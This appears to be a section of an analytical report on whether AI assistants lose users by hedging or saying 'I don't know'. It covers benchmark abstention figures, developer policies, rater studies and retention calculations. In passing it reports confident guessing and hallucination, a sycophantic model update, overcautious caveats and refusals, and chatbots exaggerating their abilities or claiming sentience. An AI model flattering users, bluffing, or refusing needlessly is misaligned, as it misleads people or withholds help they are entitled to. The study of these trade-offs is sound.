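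Experiments suggest that rater preferences and test scoring can each affect hedging without the other. Damani and colleagues used no human raters in training, yet their right-or-wrong reward, which neither favoured nor discouraged high confidence, worsened calibration on unfamiliar questions. Leng and colleagues compared copies of the same answer, so test scoring can't explain why reward models scored the confident copy higher. Neither experiment shows how much each cause contributes to a commercial assistant's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but that comparison can't separate the causes either.

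Test scores also affect assistants less directly than rewards do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence developers, who want their models to rank well. A model trained to abstain looks less capable beside one that guesses, so its developer is in the same position as the honest adviser whose rivals exaggerate.

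Test designers could fix the scoring without changing what users like. Changing the effect of raters' preferences is harder, because a developer has to decide whether the preference is a mistake. If raters chose an unhedged answer because they didn't notice it was wrong, better instructions could help. The rating guide in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores answers against the truth, giving a confident, entirely wrong answer 1 out of 5, an unconfident wrong one 2, and "I don't know" 3. If raters knew about the error and still preferred the unhedged answer, the same guide would override their preference.

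Raters are also an imperfect substitute for users. They compare two answers side by side and move on, whereas a user may act on an answer and discover that it was wrong. Preference data therefore mostly reflect first impressions, when confident advisers do best. Changing the tests won't remove this difficulty, because an assistant that does well under the new scoring will say "I don't know" more often, and participants in Nahar and colleagues' study rated that reply lowest.

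## What developers have decided about saying "I don't know"

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that their models should admit doubt. Following these rules could lose the companies approval, since people rate refusals so badly. Their models have not always followed the rules.

### Rules about doubt

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under its rule on uncertainty, as Kalai and colleagues summarise it, a model does better to indicate doubt or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

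*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline-level rule, and the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets users and developers override guidelines. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model, or a user who finds hedges irritating, could therefore tell the model to hedge less.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also warns against "excessive qualifications" on questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should just say yes, and calling the question complex breaks the rule. Because this rule is about opinions and values, it doesn't stop a model from expressing uncertainty about facts.

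Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) in training. The company wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This rules out unnecessary hedging as well as bluffing. Anthropic also rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and considers deliberately vague answers dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy.

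Anthropic suggests that honesty might be in its interest because Claude talks to so many people that a small dishonesty that seems harmless in one conversation could badly damage trust in Claude later. This applies to a company the argument that calibrated advisers, such as witnesses, do better in the end, and it also depends on users finding out about the errors. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

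According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google claims that when its newest model can't complete an action, it stops instead of making up an answer or hedging around missing evidence. Google thus treats some hedging as a fault, whereas OpenAI recommends indicating doubt. If Google's models also stop instead of hedging when they can't answer factual questions, they probably risk losing more user approval than models that hedge, judging by Kim and colleagues' experiment with hedges and Nahar and colleagues' experiment with refusals.

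### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI has published figures that show how much a model's results can change with how often it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model from 2025, with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows apply different penalties to them.

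| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

On a test that scores answers only as right or wrong, o4-mini wins by two points but makes 49 more errors. The ranking reverses if the test deducts more than 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04, for each error. Hardly anyone who relies on an answer would consider a false one that harmless.

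The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, is still far from reliable. It was right on only 22 of the 48 questions it answered (46%). A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both models under either penalty. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had answered only the questions it got right, it would have declined 78 questions instead of 52.

Users might not see the change as an improvement. Nahar and colleagues had participants rate correct answers, hallucinations and rare, unexplained refusals. If users rated these two models' replies the same way, o4-mini would average about 3.1 out of 5 and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 2.2. The real gap would be smaller, because people ask assistants for many things that both models can do. But a developer who looked only at ratings given right after each answer would keep o4-mini, which was wrong three times as often.

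### Whether newer models decline more often

Newer models have taken a harder test of the same kind. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer does neither, so the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

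Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* also gives each model a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which gives results from October, lists Gemini 4 Carbon with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The net score is the percentage of questions the model got right minus the percentage it got wrong, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. If a is the share it got right, then a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so a is about 0.59. The model therefore got about 5% wrong and declined or partly answered the remaining 37%.

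The next table does the same for other models. The limits for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 follow from their net scores and from the fact that neither model, at these settings, is in the published top three for accuracy. The limits for Gemini 4 Argon follow from its 4% hallucination rate and from the fact that it is not in the top three for net score.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
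|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 1 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, spring 2026 | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high setting | 1 | At most 65% | At most 21% | At least 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | At most 66% | At most 18% | At least 16% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | At most 48% | 2–4% | At least 50% |
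| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis published the spring net scores and the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The calculated figures are approximate because they are based on rounded numbers.

Google's models decline to answer far more often than they did in 2025. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which may explain some of the increase, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had already declined about four times as often as Gemini 3 Pro on the original questions. It got just as many right, so it mostly declined questions that Gemini 3 Pro had gotten wrong.

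OpenAI's models changed later. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) put the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, at 28%, less than a third of GPT-5's, which implies that GPT-5's rate was above 84%. The rate for GPT-5.5 was still about 86% in spring 2026, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* notes that the model knew more than its peers but admitted ignorance less often. GPT-6 Astra declined, or answered only partly, at least twice as many questions as GPT-5.5.

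xAI's Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By spring 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of any model that Artificial Analysis listed.

Anthropic may have moved the other way. Its models had the three lowest hallucination rates in November 2025, but the figures for Claude Fable 5.1 imply a rate of about 69%. The comparison is rough because Haiku, one of those three models, is small and Fable is large. A model that knows more also has fewer questions to decline, and it may be nearly right on many of those.

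A low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself, because a model can reach 0% by never answering. Before the test changed, the lowest rate (1%) belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that ranked far from the top for accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is a more useful result, but it left about half the questions without a full answer.

Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. It is also the better choice for someone looking up the dose of a drug, though someone looking for ideas to check might reasonably prefer Fable.

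These tests measure what a model can recall, but many assistants can search the web before they answer. Artificial Analysis also has no category for a wrong answer with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", so the figures don't show how often these models hedge.

### When a person can take over

Declining does less harm to the user when someone else can help. One of OpenAI's examples in the Model Spec is a customer service assistant that isn't allowed to give refunds. If a customer asks about one, the assistant should explain that a member of staff in the store has to approve it, so the customer at least knows who can decide. The assistant in this example lacks permission rather than knowledge, but the same reply would work if it were unsure whether the customer qualified.

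The business that runs the assistant also has reasons to prefer caution. Suppose a shop pays $4 in staff time each time its assistant passes a question to them, and an average of $40 to fix a wrong answer. The assistant should then pass on any question it has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong. This holds even if customers would rate an immediate answer higher, because the shop pays for the mistakes. The assistant needs a fairly good estimate of its chance of error, or it will send staff many questions it could have answered.

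AI developers give businesses that build on their models some control over when an assistant declines a request. Anthropic lets them restrict Claude to certain tasks or have it decline certain questions, but it doesn't let them have Claude give false information that could deceive users.

Most consumer assistants cannot refer questions to a person, so their developers ask users to check the answers. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Google advises people to double-check its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. Microsoft's terms describe Copilot as intended for entertainment and not for important decisions, and xAI acknowledges that its models can hallucinate.

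AI summaries can be hard to check. Sims describes a test for *The New York Times* in which the startup Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% the following February, after Google had moved to a newer model. But the share of searches in which the summary didn't match its sources rose from 37% to 56%. Someone who followed Google's advice and opened the links often couldn't have told from them whether the summary was right. Google called the test flawed because it doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi also used AI tools that may have made mistakes.

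In law and medicine, the person who takes over is often a professional with a duty to check. Tests for this kind of work can be stricter about errors. Artificial Analysis runs one with Harvey, which has supplied 120 legal tasks, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. HealthBench, an OpenAI test of 5,000 health conversations, grades models against criteria written by physicians and covers emergency referrals, where the best answer may be to send the user to a person. Such tests create an incentive to hold back that right-or-wrong tests don't. Neither test measures how often legal or medical products in use hand over to a lawyer or doctor, or whether their users mind.

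### Fear of losing users, or unreliable confidence

Developers might let their models guess because they expect users to leave an assistant that often declines to answer. Another possible explanation is that developers want their models to decline but can't tell when a model should. Better confidence estimates would fix that problem but do little about the concern over losing users.

Some of what developers write fits a fear of losing users. Anthropic warns that unhelpful answers are never automatically safe and can harm its reputation, and it describes Claude as central to its commercial success. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, accepts that models guess too much but thinks one that answered "I don't know" to everything wouldn't be very useful. Neither Anthropic nor Soule predicts that users would abandon an assistant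 for admitting real doubt. Both object to needless caution, which a well-calibrated model would avoid. But a company that expected honest models to lose users might not want to publish that, so the absence of such a prediction is only weak evidence that developers don't expect it.

By September 2025, OpenAI had a model that declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions, and the company was publicly arguing that errors are worse than abstentions. Months later, its GPT-5.5 declined or partly answered only about 6% of the questions on Artificial Analysis's test. The tests differ, but OpenAI evidently didn't make frequent abstention a condition for releasing its best model.

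Most rankings reward guessing, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro answers nearly everything, even if Google had no fear of displeasing users. Google DeepMind (2025) drew attention to accuracy in December 2025, when it announced that Gemini 3 Pro led Google's own set of factual tests with a score of 68.8%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) confirms that these scores measure accuracy, so answering nearly everything would not have hurt the model's score.

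More technical evidence suggests that models' confidence is unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that OpenAI wants future versions to know when they are unsure. It cites as progress a model that admitted it couldn't solve an open mathematical problem, which earlier versions had answered wrongly, and that refused to guess at the hardest question in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI expected to bring these improvements to its commercial models within months. This progress suggests that OpenAI wasn't holding back honest models only to please users.

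Kalai and colleagues add that a little knowledge can make it harder to judge when to say "I don't know". A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one with some knowledge has to work out whether it has enough to answer. Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism that may cause models to misjudge this, according to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026). In the model they studied, an internal "I don't know" signal was on by default, and recognising a familiar name turned it off. Sometimes the model recognised a name but lacked the answer, and made one up. Training may not easily fix this. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction early in training might have other undesirable effects.

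Google's results make this explanation less convincing for simple facts. When Gemini 4 Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time, and it declined or partly answered about 89% of the questions it couldn't get right. To do this, a model must be good at distinguishing the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Other leading developers could probably get closer to these results than they have, unless Google has found a method they lack. The explanation remains strong for other kinds of task. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, even GPT-5.5's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

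Developers could partly explain why a model guesses by telling it to answer only above a stated confidence, then raising that threshold. If its errors fell sharply while it kept most of its right answers, its usual guessing would be a choice. If it withheld right and wrong answers at similar rates, the problem would be that its confidence doesn't track its accuracy.

The commercial incentive may also be changing. Tom's Hardware suggests that a low hallucination score could be a significant selling point with governments and institutions, which have more to lose from errors than casual users do. Anthropic's more cautious models have also done well with voters on Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. In April 2026, Opus models held most of the top places, while GPT-5.5 was seventh for text. On Artificial Analysis's test, Opus 4.7 had declined or only partly answered at least 14% of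 questions, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Votes reflect many other things, and few people ask obscure factual questions on Arena, so this shows only that a model can decline more often than a rival and still be popular.

Gemini 4 Carbon could become a better test, because it has broad knowledge and often abstains from answering. But Google is offering it to cybersecurity defenders first, and they are probably more willing than most people to accept "I don't know" from a machine.

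## Whether lower ratings become lost users or revenue

Low ratings cost a developer money only if people leave, pay less or switch to a rival. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's stated willingness to rely on the system, and Nahar and colleagues' participants gave unexplained refusals almost the lowest possible score. But neither experiment involved a subscription that participants could cancel, so the results don't show whether lower ratings lead to lost users or revenue.

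### A test that would settle the question

A developer could measure any loss by randomly assigning users of a live assistant to receive answers with more or fewer hedges for several weeks. The answers would otherwise be the same, and the developer would count how many people in each group returned, cancelled or paid. Usage logs don't show whether someone who left went to a rival, so the developer would also have to survey some of those who left.

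No published test of this kind has turned up, though developers have enough users to run one and may have done so privately. Suppose each hedge has a 0.1% chance of driving a user away, people see ten hedges a month, and 5% of users would leave each month anyway. Hedging would raise the monthly loss to about 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need about 8,000 people in each group. That is far more than the 599 in Nahar and colleagues' study, but very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

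A commercial trial can measure revenue, as *Selling in the Wild* (2026) does for sales chatbots. The trial compares visitors who see a chatbot with visitors who don't across 100 websites, but it doesn't compare different amounts of hedging. Its main outcome is revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, on the 85 sites that take orders or bookings.

Subtracting refunds could change the result of a test of hedging. In an invented example, a chatbot tells 1,000 visitors that a $100 coat is waterproof. Thirty buy it, and eight of them return it after the first rain. A second chatbot tells another 1,000 visitors that it isn't sure the coat is waterproof. It sells 25 coats and two are returned. The confident chatbot sells more coats, but after refunds it brings in $2,200 and the cautious one brings in $2,300.

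Counting visits can also mislead. Someone who comes back three times to get a wrong answer corrected looks like a keen user. Visit counts also understate the value of a subscriber who asks fewer questions but keeps paying, since that subscriber brings in the same revenue and costs less to serve.

### Paying for a tool after seeing its mistakes

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured what people would pay to use an AI tool, but did not vary how much the tool hedged. In the study, 577 US adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. A random draw set the price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so they had no reason to bid more or less than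 they thought the chance was worth.

The last column of the table multiplies the reward by the success rate that participants had seen.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People pay less for a tool after seeing it fail, but in this experiment they reacted much less than the success rates justified. Four more errors reduced the expected reward by 20 cents but the average bid by only six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration, however many errors it showed.

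Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was only about a cent and not significant. Errors on easy tasks may therefore cost a developer little more than errors on hard ones. The tool never expressed any doubt, so the experiment can't show whether a warning before each failure would have kept bids higher.

It is easier to ask people what they would pay. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries chat with four unnamed assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, though nobody had to pay. Participants preferred models that the researchers had trained on people's preferences, but that training also made the models wordier and more sycophantic. Payments that people state straight after a chat may therefore have the same weakness as ratings.

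*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes a method that could measure how much money a hedge adds to or takes from an answer's value to users. Raters say how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. They could compare the confident and hedged answers about spironolactone this way, first without knowing that both are wrong and again after finding out. The first amount would show how much people would pay for an answer that sounds sure, and the second would show whether they still want that answer once they know it is wrong. None of these three studies asked people to pay for a more candid assistant.

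### Replies to hedged answers in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied hedges in ordinary use by analysing 489,283 answers from ChatGPT and other assistants, each with the user's next message. People had shared these conversations publicly or agreed to give them to researchers. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified these replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

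Uncertain wording made little difference to how users replied. After adjusting for topic, model, length and other factors, it was associated with 10% higher odds that the user would check the answer rather than accept it, and 4% higher odds that they would challenge it rather than accept it. If 100 replies to unhedged answers included 71 that accepted, 12 that checked and 17 that challenged, the figures for hedged answers would be about 70, 13 and 17. The differences were much larger for refusals, where the odds of checking were 83% higher and the odds of challenging were about twice as high.

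These figures can't show whether hedges drive people away, because Biswas and Lin left out answers that got no reply. If 60 of 100 people reply to an unhedged answer and 50 of another 100 reply to a hedged one, the figures will be identical as long as the same share of repliers in each group checks the answer, even though ten more people stopped after the hedge. Even counting those ten wouldn't show whether hedging drove them away, because people also stop when they have what they came for.

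The study can't show that hedges caused the extra checking either. Assistants may hedge more on hard questions or when they are wrong, and the researchers didn't test whether the answers were right. They detected hedges by searching for phrases such as "may be" anywhere in an answer. When a reviewer looked at about 20 of the flagged answers, only 72% actually expressed uncertainty. The data also don't include checks that users made on other websites.

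The pattern also depended on the task. In technical conversations, hedging was associated with 8% higher odds that users checked the answer but 14% lower odds that they challenged it. Perhaps people fixing a program treat "this may be the cause" as a suggestion to test, and have less reason to argue with it than with a flat claim. When people were looking for information, hedging was associated with 8% higher odds of each.

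It is mildly reassuring for developers that hedges don't seem to provoke much more argument among people who stay in the conversation. But a user who asks for a source may be interested or annoyed, so replies are a poor measure of approval even among those who stay.

### The signals that companies watch

Developers can see whether users come back, and they must decide how much weight to give that against other evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and started withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the update on a small number of users, with good results on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released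 it because users liked it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) also reports, citing four employees, that people in the test were more likely to return daily. The update concerned flattery rather than hedging, so it provides no estimate of the users or revenue lost to hedging. In releasing it, OpenAI let ratings and usage outweigh its experts' doubts. The company later promised to block releases over problems such as hallucination, even when tests with users look good. It also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

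OpenAI remained under pressure to keep users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In March 2026, OpenAI announced fewer refusals and caveats in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), after users had complained that the previous model could be overly cautious or preachy.

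Most of those caveats seem to have been about safety. In OpenAI's main example, the older model begins its answer to a question about archery by explaining at length what it can't help with. The company also reported fewer hallucinations, so removing caveats doesn't seem to have made the model less accurate. It gave no figures for users gained or lost. The announcement shows that OpenAI thinks needless caveats annoy people, but it isn't evidence that users leave when a model expresses honest doubt.

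Complaints don't reliably show how many users will leave. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested loudly. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or about 100,000 people, still used the model every day. A group that size can post many complaints about hedging while other users keep using the product as before.

Long conversations aren't a clear sign of approval either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tended to continue longer after a chatbot exaggerated its abilities or claimed to be sentient. The users were in delusional spirals, and the exaggeration may not have caused them to stay. But a developer who rewarded long conversations might encourage false claims along with useful answers.

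### A break-even calculation

Even without a live test, a developer can work out what would have to be true for hedging to keep more users than it loses. Let c be the chance that a hedge drives a user away, and w the share of hedged answers that are wrong. Let L be the extra chance that a user leaves after discovering a confident error rather than a hedged one, and d the share of errors that users discover. Each hedge costs c users on average and saves w × d × L. Hedging therefore pays when

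d > c/(wL).

With invented values of 0.1% for c, 50% for w and 1% for L, hedging keeps more users than it drives away if users discover more than 0.001/(0.5 × 0.01), or 20%, of errors. At exactly 20%, the hedges in 10,000 answers drive away ten users. Half the answers are wrong, and users discover 1,000 of these 5,000 errors. If the assistant had stated the answers confidently, those discoveries would have driven away ten more users (1% of 1,000), the same number that the hedges drove away.

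The next table keeps c at 0.1% and shows the share of errors that users must discover for hedging to gain users, at other values of w and L, all invented. "Never" means hedging loses users, or at best breaks even, whatever share they discover.

| Hedged answers that are wrong (w) | L = 0.5% | L = 1% | L = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | Never | Never |
| 10% | Never | Never | 50% |
| 25% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
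| 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time and hedges at random is in the top row. To reach the 50% row, it has to hedge wrong answers at 19 times the rate of right ones, for example by hedging 57% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones.

Existing methods can fall far short of that. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, the model's own hedges were barely more likely than randomly placed ones to fall on wrong moves. If the method separated wrong answers from right ones equally well for an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time, about 6% of its hedges would fall on wrong answers. With L at 1%, the gains from such hedges could never offset the losses.

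Hedges might also affect how people treat unhedged answers. When the model chose its own hedges, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves it failed to flag, compared with 56% when there were no hedges. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the errors an assistant fails to flag do more harm when it hedges other answers.

The formula assumes that people discover hedged and unhedged errors equally often, but in Sah and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to check a cautious adviser. Suppose 1.5% of users leave after discovering a confident error and 0.5% leave after discovering a hedged one, so L is still 1%. If a hedge doubles the chance of discovery, hedging has a net benefit only when users would have discovered more than 40%, rather than 20%, of the errors without it. However, people who find an error because the assistant warned them might be grateful, and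 so less likely to leave than this example assumes.

Nobody has measured c or L. The table ranks the nearest field and payment evidence by how much it helps.

| Rank | Evidence | What it adds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthis and colleagues | People pay less after seeing errors, which makes a positive L more plausible | Any hedged errors for comparison |
| 2 | Biswas and Lin | Hedges provoke little extra argument, which is compatible with a small c | People who left without replying |
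| 3 | OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update | A developer can measure return visits before a release | Any change in hedging |
| 4 | Kirk and colleagues | People can put a price on an assistant after a chat | Real payments and any change in hedging |

L is more doubtful than c. People in the witness experiments judged confident errors more harshly, but Warren and colleagues found no clear sign that a chatbot's confidence display affected whether people wanted to use it once they knew if it had been right. If L is zero, hedging can't make up for the users it loses, however many errors people discover. The value of c is probably higher where people can easily switch to an equally good assistant that sounds surer, as buyers did when advisers competed for customers.

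### Casual users, professionals and firms

The balance differs between groups of users because some discover more errors and lose more from them. The next table uses invented inputs for two kinds of user, with half of the hedged answers assumed to be wrong.

| User | c | L | Errors discovered | Share needed | Does hedging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | No |
| Professional | 0.05% | 3% | 50% | 3% | Yes |

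A casual user who asks about an old war or a film may never discover a mistake and loses little from it, so a developer that cares only about keeping customers has a reason to leave hedges out of answers to that user. But a hedge can benefit the user even if the developer gains nothing, for example when it leads someone to avoid a dangerous dose.

An average value of c also hides differences between casual users. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty in a science news story had no overall effect. Readers who liked to hear about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed it. Readers who didn't like to hear about it found the story less credible if an outside scientist raised the doubt. Hedges might therefore keep some users and drive away others, and a setting that let users choose whether to see them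 would reduce the loss.

Professionals have more reason to check answers, and other people often check their work too. Biswas and Lin mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI had invented. In the conversations they studied, people also questioned answers more often when they had a practical problem to solve. Users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers in 14.0% of longer technical conversations, but in only 5.2% of longer conversations about writing. Many people with technical problems aren't professionals, but the difference suggests that programmers would find errors more often than people who want help with a letter.

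A firm that uses an assistant loses money from the assistant's mistakes even if nobody traces them to the assistant. The firm can therefore benefit from hedges that would make many users leave a consumer product. The shop, for example, saves money when its assistant passes doubtful questions to staff.

When a firm buys an assistant for its staff, the developer has to please both the buyer and the staff. Employees who find hedges irritating usually can't cancel the contract, but they may stop using the assistant, and the buyer may not renew if usage is low. But one expensive confident error could lose the developer every user at the firm at once. The buyer can also test several assistants on the firm's own past cases before signing, which should help an assistant whose stated confidence matches its accuracy.
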